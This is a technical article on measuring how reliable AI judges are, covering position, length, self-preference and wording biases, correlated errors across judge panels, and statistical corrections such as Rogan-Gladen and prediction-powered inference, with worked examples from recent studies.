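If testers accept that several scores can be right, careless graders have an excuse. Someone who skims an answer and marks it 5 can call the score a difference of opinion, and a developer can say the same when their judge disagrees with the doctors. Response sets may even reward a judge for not deciding. On the third reply, a judge that always accepts both "yes" and "no" has a squared distance of 0.13 from the human shares, which is closer than the 0.53 of the judge that accepts only "yes".

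But only some answers have more than one defensible score, and even for those, not every score is defensible. If a reply called the parent an idiot, all ten graders would presumably accept only "yes", and the judge that always accepts both "yes" and "no" would have a distance of 1. A test set therefore needs plenty of clear cases to detect a grader that never settles on one score.

Another check is whether a grader is consistent. Guerdan and colleagues define a person's *stable response set* as the options they would keep endorsing when they did the task carefully. Selecting an option outside that set, or leaving out one inside it, is an error. A tester can look for such errors by giving a grader the same answer twice without telling them. A grader who accepts only "yes" on Monday and only "no" on Thursday, and can't say what changed, probably doesn't hold a principled minority view. Large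 exam boards similarly give graders scripts whose scores the board already knows, without identifying them, which helps the board notice when a grader becomes stricter or more lenient.

In their software guide, the researchers say that even hasty response sets can be good enough for ranking judges, since every judge is compared against the same human errors. They still recommend attention checks when measuring how good a judge is in absolute terms. The claim about rankings probably doesn't hold when graders tick both boxes to save time, because their ratings would push every label towards "both" and favour a judge that does the same.

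Requiring reasons makes carelessness harder to hide, because the grader has to point to something in the answer and connect it to the standard. It doesn't fully protect against poor grading, though. In the study of school science units, experts accepted most of Claude's reasons but rejected most of its scores. Nagl proposes that a judge quote a passage for each criterion, but acknowledges that the quotation shows only where the passage is, so someone still has to read it and decide whether it meets the criterion.

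## Systematic errors that repetition does not remove

A judge can quote the right passage, follow the rubric and give the same verdict every time, yet still favour whichever answer it reads first. Repeating the same test won't reveal this. A tester has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and see whether the verdict changes. Verdicts also vary a little between identical runs, so the tester needs to repeat the original test unchanged for comparison.

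### Which biases change a ranking

The formula for the bathroom scales had a single bias term. To see what a bias does to a ranking, it helps to split that term in two:

$$X_i = T_i + b + d_i + e_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score of system $i$, $T_i$ its true quality, $b$ the bias that every system receives, $d_i$ the bias that only system $i$ receives, and $e_i$ the noise. The difference between two systems is then

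$$X_1 - X_2 = (T_1 - T_2) + (d_1 - d_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

and $b$ has cancelled out. Suppose two systems deserve 7.0 and 7.2. A judge that adds 0.8 to every score gives them 7.8 and 8.0, so the better system still leads. If the judge adds another 0.5 to the first system because both come from the same company, the first system leads by 0.3. More repeats or more questions only make that wrong result more precise.

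A bias that affects every system equally can still let bad answers pass, or push good and excellent answers to the same maximum score. Applying one rule to every system doesn't guarantee that the bias affects them equally. If a judge rewards length, for example, the system that writes the longest answers benefits most.

### The order of the answers

*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in a comparison. Running every comparison in both orders tests for it.

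Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this on a large scale. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They set the temperature to zero and suppressed the built-in reasoning of the models that have it, so the results may differ for judges that reason first. They define position bias as

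$$|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5|$$

On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows six of the judges, with Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench in the second column.

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Position bias | Verdicts that change with the order, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
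| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most repeatable verdicts of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, but they also had the two largest position biases. A tester who checked only repeatability would have ranked them first. MiniMax M2.7 changed its MT-Bench verdicts almost as often as Qwen did when the answers were swapped, but its changes favored the two positions roughly equally. Some of these changes were probably ordinary noise, since its verdicts were also less repeatable.

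The position bias figures are hard to interpret because they don't fit the published formula. If a judge never declares ties, only changed verdicts can move its share of first-answer picks away from 50%, because a verdict that stays the same when the order changes picks the first answer in exactly one of the two orders. The share can move by at most half the percentage of changed verdicts, so a judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts can have a position bias of at most about 0.095. Qwen's reported bias is twice that. Ties could explain the difference, or the researchers may have subtracted second-answer wins from first-answer wins. The percentages in the last two columns are easier to rely on.

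Order effects seem to have shrunk in the strongest judges. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 25–50% of verdicts changed with the order. In their own data, the median was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although different test questions may account for part of the drop.

Older judges can be very sensitive to the order of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of four openly available models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of verdicts overall and in 78.8% of Gemma's. Noise alone can't produce rates this high, because independent reruns of a two-way choice disagree at most half the time.

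The usual remedy, which Brocai and Becker used, is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also discards any real preference between the answers when the verdicts conflict. With Gemma, only about a fifth of the comparisons would still have a winner.

A cheaper remedy is to randomize the order in which the judge sees the two answers. If a judge follows position in 20% of comparisons and quality in the rest, a system that should win 70% of the time wins $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7$, or 66%. One that should win 40% wins 42%. The win rates move towards 50%, but the systems are still ranked correctly.

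### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, their judges matched the human verdict 79–85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38–0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that 85% agreement on this test set corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

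$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.85 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.71$$

That is far too high. The researchers describe the human labels as balanced between A, B and tie, which would put chance agreement at one third and kappa at about 0.78. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it.

Ties probably explain much of the 37-point gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the human graders called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If a third of the labels are ties, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons. A judge that gets 85% of the non-ties right agrees on 57% of all comparisons, and recognising about a quarter of the ties would bring it to 65%. On these assumptions, leaving out the ties accounts for roughly 20 points of the gap and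 correcting for chance accounts for 17.

Human ties can't fully explain the mismatch between kappa and raw agreement, because JudgeBench has no ties and its figures are inconsistent too. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of its labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%. Judges that accurate must choose A and B in nearly the same proportions as the labels, so their chance agreement should be nearly equal. But the reported kappas, 0.841 for Gemini and 0.875 for Claude, imply chance agreement of 0.77 and 0.65. Kappa and raw agreement probably cover different items here too, perhaps because the judges sometimes declared ties themselves. Reporting kappa is still sensible, but nobody should use the pairing of 85% agreement with a kappa of 0.48 to convert one measure into the other.

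A model's rank also depends heavily on the test set. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three test sets.

### Length

*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of what they contain. To isolate it, a tester has to hold the content fixed. For example, the tester could take Reply A, the short answer to the parent of the feverish child, and add three sentences that only repeat its advice about drinks. A judge that then raises the score is rewarding length. Even an unchanged score may be too high, since a tired parent now has more to read.

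Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, for all 21 judges. They contrast this with studies from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variance to length. They recommend that testers stop treating length as a leading concern under ordinary pairwise instructions, but note that they tried only one set of instructions.

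The low correlation may not mean that length bias has almost disappeared. The test used ordinary answers, which can differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two. It is also surprisingly low. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that human graders in MT-Bench chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that agrees with such graders 80% of the time, and whose disagreements are unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer about 62% of the time, which should produce a clearly positive correlation. The two papers selected their comparisons differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but the effect may also have cancelled out when Norman and colleagues combined the two orders. A direct test with padded answers would settle whether length bias remains.

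If the test finds a length bias, a tester can set a length limit in the task or adjust the results for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google also recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Google also suggests comparing two different models' scores, but this is less useful here because two judges that both reward length will agree.

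### A judge's own answers and its relatives'

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Family preference* is its tendency to favour answers from related models by the same developer. Both are hard to measure, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be ranking them correctly.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold judgment" of answer quality from the score a judge gives its own answers. This removes the credit a good answer deserves, as long as the gold judgments are sound. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method using the majority verdicts of three other AI models as the gold judgments, and those models can have biases of their own.

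Roytburg and colleagues point out a second difficulty. If a judge answered a maths question wrongly, it probably can't tell which of two answers is right, and it may vote for its own out of ignorance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the two probabilities:

$$\Delta s = s_J(\text{own wrong answer}) - s_J(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

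where $s_J$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over a better one. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for someone else's 38% of the time, its self-preference is only two points.

The control removed much of the effect that earlier studies had reported. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Gemma 2 9B still favoured itself by 22.9 points on AlpacaEval's instructions, down from an apparent 43.5%. About half of the experiments that the researchers reproduced lost statistical significance. (They also give a figure of 89.6%, but the introduction uses it for the self-preference that uncertainty explains and the abstract for the results that survived.)

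Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, without letting any judge grade its own text. Judges from four families compared answers from the same four families on 194 prompts, in both orders. The researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because comparing how one judge treats different families confuses bias with answer quality. By that second measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased toward Qwen's answers (16 points) and the Yi judge appears unbiased, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

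| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family scored between 3.4 and 8.4 points higher with its own judge. Familiarity may be part of the reason, though the researchers don't claim that it causes the preference. The judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of text from their own family as to other text, and the advantage shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for this difference.

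The average advantage of 6.7 points could change the order of a close leaderboard. It would turn an even match into a win rate of 56.7%, a lead of about 47 Elo points. It is also larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2. A panel with one judge from each family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With four judges, Gemma would gain a quarter of 8.4 points and Llama a quarter of 3.4, leaving Gemma with an unearned advantage of about 1.25 points over Llama, more than the median gap of 1.09 in that top ten. Judges from families with no system in the comparison are safer.

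The evidence on newer judges is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge it tested. Each judge placed its own answers higher than other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 on a rank-based measure. Ranks are a better guide than raw scores because a strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors, even though by raw scores it appeared to be the hardest of all on its own answers.

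*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 appeared to favour itself most, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The judges differed considerably, though, so a particular judge could still favour itself even though the average was near zero. Anyone using a model to grade related models should first test that model for self-preference.

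### The wording of the instructions

A judge can give different verdicts when the same instruction is worded differently. *JudgeSense*, for example, pairs "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Any single wording can shift a judge's verdicts in the same way on every run, so repeating the run does not remove this error either.

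Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items in four tasks. Each judge saw every item under two wordings and again under an unchanged one. The cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between identical runs}$$

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Because models from one company tend to share weaknesses, the researchers also grouped the judges by company. After that, only the losses for coherence and factuality were clearly above two points, the level the researchers regard as large enough to matter.

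Repeating the same instruction doesn't show how much a judge's ratings depend on the wording. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same coherence ratings when given the same instruction twice, but rewording the instruction changed a third of them. Most such changes were one step on the scale. When the researchers merged the five rating levels into "high" and "low", the average loss across judges fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

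Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of coherence ratings through the ordinary interface, but on only 68.4% inside an agent harness, software that gave it the items in batches of fifty. The measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge was less reliable. The researchers therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

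Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* in which the correct answer always came first and one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". The new version fixes both faults, but it includes no OpenAI models, and nobody has independently checked that both instructions in each pair call for the same judgment.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) made larger changes to the instructions. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, and the answers stayed the same in every run. Yorke varied the criteria, whether the judge gave an explanation before its verdict, and whether the instructions described the task as coding help. Yorke ran each of the eight resulting set-ups at least twice at temperature zero.

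Rerunning the default set-up unchanged moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Many verdicts were close because Yorke had chosen two models of nearly equal strength.

Yorke calculated the effect of new instructions by taking the share of outcomes that differed between the two set-ups and subtracting the set-ups' average rerun rate.

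| Change from the default | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed | Changed by the new set-up's own rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding help | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Return only a label | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

The label-only judge was much more repeatable than the default judge but gave very different verdicts. It declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default, and reversed the winner on only 4.0%. Yorke can't attribute this to the missing explanation alone, because the label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors. The coding description most clearly affected the results on the mathematics prompts, where it was false.

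Across all 17 runs, only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome. Almost no labels were available to show which outcomes were correct, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. The accuracy-first and default instructions are interchangeable for comparing two models, but not for deciding which of two answers to keep as a training example. Yorke advises choosing a few reasonable alternative set-ups in advance, running each twice, and reporting the individual changes along with the overall score. Choosing the set-ups in advance prevents a developer from trying eight versions and publishing the most flattering one.

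### Context the judge didn't need

Source passages help a judge, but other extra material can sway it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how judges react to seeing other people's opinions. An AI model answered a question, read responses attributed to six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the final answer twice, once on its own and once with the six responses visible. The answer was identical both times, so only the judge's reaction to the responses could change the rating.

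That design separates two effects that an ordinary evaluation would mix. The responses changed the answers themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a text classifier estimated that the answers' support for a chosen false claim rose from 14.2% without any responses to 32.6% after all six people had made the claim.

The six people's responses also changed the ratings of identical answers, but the direction depended on the judge. Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when all six people were right and lower when all were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed almost no pattern in either direction on TruthfulQA. The reverse pattern may occur because correct responses work like a reference answer and expose faults in the answer under review. The statistical model doesn't include whether the answer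 agreed with the six people, so it can't show whether Mistral rated answers higher for agreeing with the majority.

Guerra and colleagues compare the problem to clinical trials, where the people assessing patients often don't know who received the treatment. A judge could likewise rate the answer alone, then rate it again after seeing the discussion, with both ratings reported. They also recommend publishing each judge's results separately, because the average for a panel with both Mistral and Gemma could stay the same even if each judge changed its rating of the same answer.

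## What statistics can recover from imperfect graders

Suppose five judges have each marked the same 1,000 replies "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and nobody has checked their verdicts. The tester can take a vote, or use the pattern of agreement to estimate how accurate each judge is. Neither method can reveal a mistake that all five judges make. The tester needs human labels to find those mistakes, but a few hundred may be enough to correct a score based on thousands of replies.

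### Majority votes and vetoes

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, it is right 94.2% of the time. Running one judge repeatedly only reveals its usual verdict, but a different judge may be right where the first is wrong. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a framework for evaluating AI models, cites an experiment in which a panel of varied smaller models beat a single leading judge at as little as a seventh of the cost. *Language Model Council* (2024), which had 20 models judge one another, reports that pooling their verdicts reduced self-preference.

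A panel can also do worse than its best member, because a simple vote gives every judge the same weight. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

Voting doesn't help much if the judges share the same bias. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 AI models write feedback on 366 faulty school programs and then judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

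Jain and colleagues used the judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the worst by majority vote was off by 14.8. Much of the majority vote's error came from unreadable verdicts, which counted against the feedback because feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass. Repairing most of these verdicts reduced the error to 4.8 points, but majority voting still identified only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

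A *minority veto*, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The estimate was good mainly because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancelled out. Out of 100 pieces of feedback, 93 of them valid, the veto would wrongly reject about four and wrongly accept about five, giving an estimate of 94% valid. If half the feedback were invalid and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the estimate would be 82%. The veto would also be a poor filter, since it accepts more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

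The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold for the veto. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no threshold could have caught it without rejecting everything.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Agreement between judges can help show which of them deserve more weight. Suppose judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer is good or bad, and the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

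$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

which rearranges to

$$2c_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $2a_1 - 1$ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, without a single gold label. (The square root could also be −0.8, which would make judge 1 right only 10% of the time, so the tester has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

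Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It allows a grader to be better at recognising good answers than bad ones, and works roughly like this:

1. A program takes the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional label.
2. It compares each judge with those labels and estimates how often the judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones.
3. It recalculates the probability that each answer is good, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
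4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its weight is $\ln(a/(1-a))$, where $a$ is its accuracy. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The best judge in the panel of three would therefore outvote the other two, and the panel would be right 90% of the time instead of 79%.

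The method assumes that judges' mistakes are unrelated to one another among answers that deserve the same verdict. It also assumes that a judge is as likely to misgrade one of these answers as any other, although a subtle dosing mistake is harder to spot than an insult.

### A reliability number for each judge

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to pairwise verdicts. Their ranking model, which they published at the machine learning conference ICML, extends the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability number $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$:

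$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\gamma_k(s_i - s_j))}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the two systems. If system $i$ is one unit stronger, a judge with a $\gamma$ of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. At zero, the judge's verdicts are coin tosses. A program looks for the strengths and reliabilities that together make the observed verdicts most probable, so verdicts from erratic judges have little effect on the ranking.

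Treating judges as equally reliable when they aren't can produce a leaderboard that looks precise but is wrong. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. The new model's intervals still contained them about 95% of the time, but the simulated judges behaved exactly as that model assumes.

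The researchers also had ten AI judges grade real answers from 20 early language models in Chatbot Arena. The ordinary model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.970 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.996 for the new model's. The new model ranked GPT-4 first, while the ordinary one ranked it third, behind two Claude models. But the new model's strength estimates for GPT-4 (0.728) and Claude-v1 (0.725) each had a margin of about 0.21, too large to show which was stronger.

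In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. This is weaker evidence because the rankings were compared with the new model's own ranking from the full set of verdicts.

$\gamma$ measures how sharply a judge separates systems along the ranking that the model has inferred from all the judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that this is not a measure of correctness. If most of the panel rewards length, a judge that does so consistently will get a high $\gamma$, and a judge that ignores length may look unreliable. The model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once it has accounted for the systems' strengths and each judge's $\gamma$. The researchers leave shared errors among similar judges to future work.

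### When all the judges make the same mistake

Suppose three judges are all wrong about the same 20% of answers. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their true accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%. Any two of them agree on

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.856$$

of the answers, and the agreement formula then gives each judge an accuracy of 92%. Without the shared mistakes it would have given 90%. The shared mistakes therefore raise the estimated accuracy by two points while lowering the true accuracy by 18.

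The verdicts alone would not reveal the error, because these three judges all agree on 78.4% of the answers, the same rate as three judges that really were 92% accurate and made independent mistakes.

Adding judges helps only if some of them don't make the same mistake as the others. If two judges out of ten share a weakness, the tester may notice that they agree unusually often. But if all ten accept a bad answer, their verdicts are identical to those for a good answer that all ten accept, so no calculation that uses only the verdicts can tell the two answers apart.

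In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch looked for mistakes shared by five graders (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). Three were lower-priced judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two were *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, so it might make different mistakes from a judge that reasons in words first. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, taken from public datasets with human labels.

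The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets that mostly used graded scales. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers would expect 50.3% if the errors were independent. They based the expected figure on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, so a general tendency to mark too low doesn't explain the gap. The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

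More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. A panel's median verdict was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. Keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to one of the cheaper judges gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the test data.

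Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Several people graded each of 72 items behind Jev's confident mistakes, and they disagreed on 62 of them. The 96% rate is also higher than the rate for mistakes in general, because the sample contains only the most confident ones. But across all of Jev's errors, the judges still repeated more of them than expected on each of the seven datasets, by 8.6 to 34.2 points.

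A simple formula shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. If the errors in $n$ judges' scores vary equally and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

### Why a finer scale makes ranking harder

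Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, asked what a tester could learn from unlimited unlabelled scores without assuming that judges make independent errors. They found that if answers are either right or wrong, and a judge's error rates are the same for every system, the tester can rank the systems by how many of their answers the judge accepts, but can't tell how good each system is. The ranking is correct as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

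With three or more levels, the scores may not even settle the ranking. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, judge's scores | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| System Y, judge's scores | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 |
| System X, if the judge is lenient | 20 | 70 | 10 | 1.9 |
| System Y, if the judge is lenient | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.8 |

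If the judge makes no mistakes, the first two rows show the true scores and system Y is better. If the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, the last two rows show the true scores and system X is better, even though the judge treats both systems the same way. The tester has only the first two rows and can't tell which situation applies, no matter how many answers the judge scores.

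Vossler and colleagues suggest stating in advance which error patterns are plausible and checking whether the ranking changes across them. Their intervals, which include this uncertainty, contained the true values more often than ordinary intervals did. In the example, someone would have to check only a few of the 2s by hand.

### Correcting a score with human labels

Suppose people label 200 answers from an AI system, accepting 96 and rejecting 104. The judge accepts 91 of the 96 good answers, so its *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it accepts, is about 0.95. It rejects 73 of the 104 bad ones, so its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it rejects, is about 0.70. The judge then grades another 1,000 answers from the same system and accepts 60% of them.

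Some of the accepted answers are good and some are bad. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the share $p$ that the judge accepts is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For this judge, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

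As a check, if 46 of 100 answers are good, the judge accepts about 44 of the good ones and 16 of the 54 bad ones, or 60 in total. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

The uncorrected score is too high on average when fewer than 86% of a system's answers are good, and too low when more than 86% are. At 86%, this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The uncorrected score also understates differences between systems, because the formula multiplies every true difference by 0.65. If one system is truly ten points better than another, its uncorrected score will be only 6.5 points higher.

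The correction reverses this shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the raw score. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, roughly like many in the Singapore study, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one point in the raw score becomes an error of nearly five. If the denominator is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, and the true score can't be recovered from its verdicts.

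Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend the correction to scales with more levels. The tester then needs to know, for each score an answer might deserve, how often the judge gives each of the other scores. In a simulation with six levels, the judge put 633 of 1,000 papers into the two middle categories when only 550 belonged there, and the correction brought the count to 544. But a ten-point scale has 90 error rates to estimate, so 200 labels would be far too few without further assumptions.

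### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels more directly. On the 200 labelled answers, the judge accepted 122, or 61%, while the human graders accepted 48%. The judge was therefore 0.13 too high on average. Subtracting this from its score on the other 1,000 answers gives

$$0.60 - (0.61 - 0.48) = 0.47$$

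The method also works for scores from 1 to 10, since it needs only the average difference between the judge and the humans.

The labelled answers have to resemble the ones the judge grades later. Suppose the team had labelled answers from a better system, 80% of them good. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would accept 82% of them, overstating the share of good answers by only 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from the new system's acceptance rate would give 0.58. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 0.46, because it doesn't require the share of good answers to stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ran a simulation in which only this share differed between the labelled and unlabelled answers, and found that prediction-powered inference became biased but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.

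### How many answers and how many labels

A corrected score has two sources of sampling error, because both the graded answers and the labelled answers are samples. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad answers with human labels. For prediction-powered inference, the variance is

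$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{judge})}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{judge} - \text{human})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the total number of labelled answers. The table shows the 95% margins of error for the example, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 1,000 judged, 200 labelled | 10,000 judged, 200 labelled | 10,000 judged, 2,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 60% | ±3.0 | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
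| Rogan-Gladen correction | 46% | ±9.2 | ±8.1 | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47% | ±6.4 | ±5.7 | ±2.0 |
| Human labels alone | 48% | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | ±2.2 |

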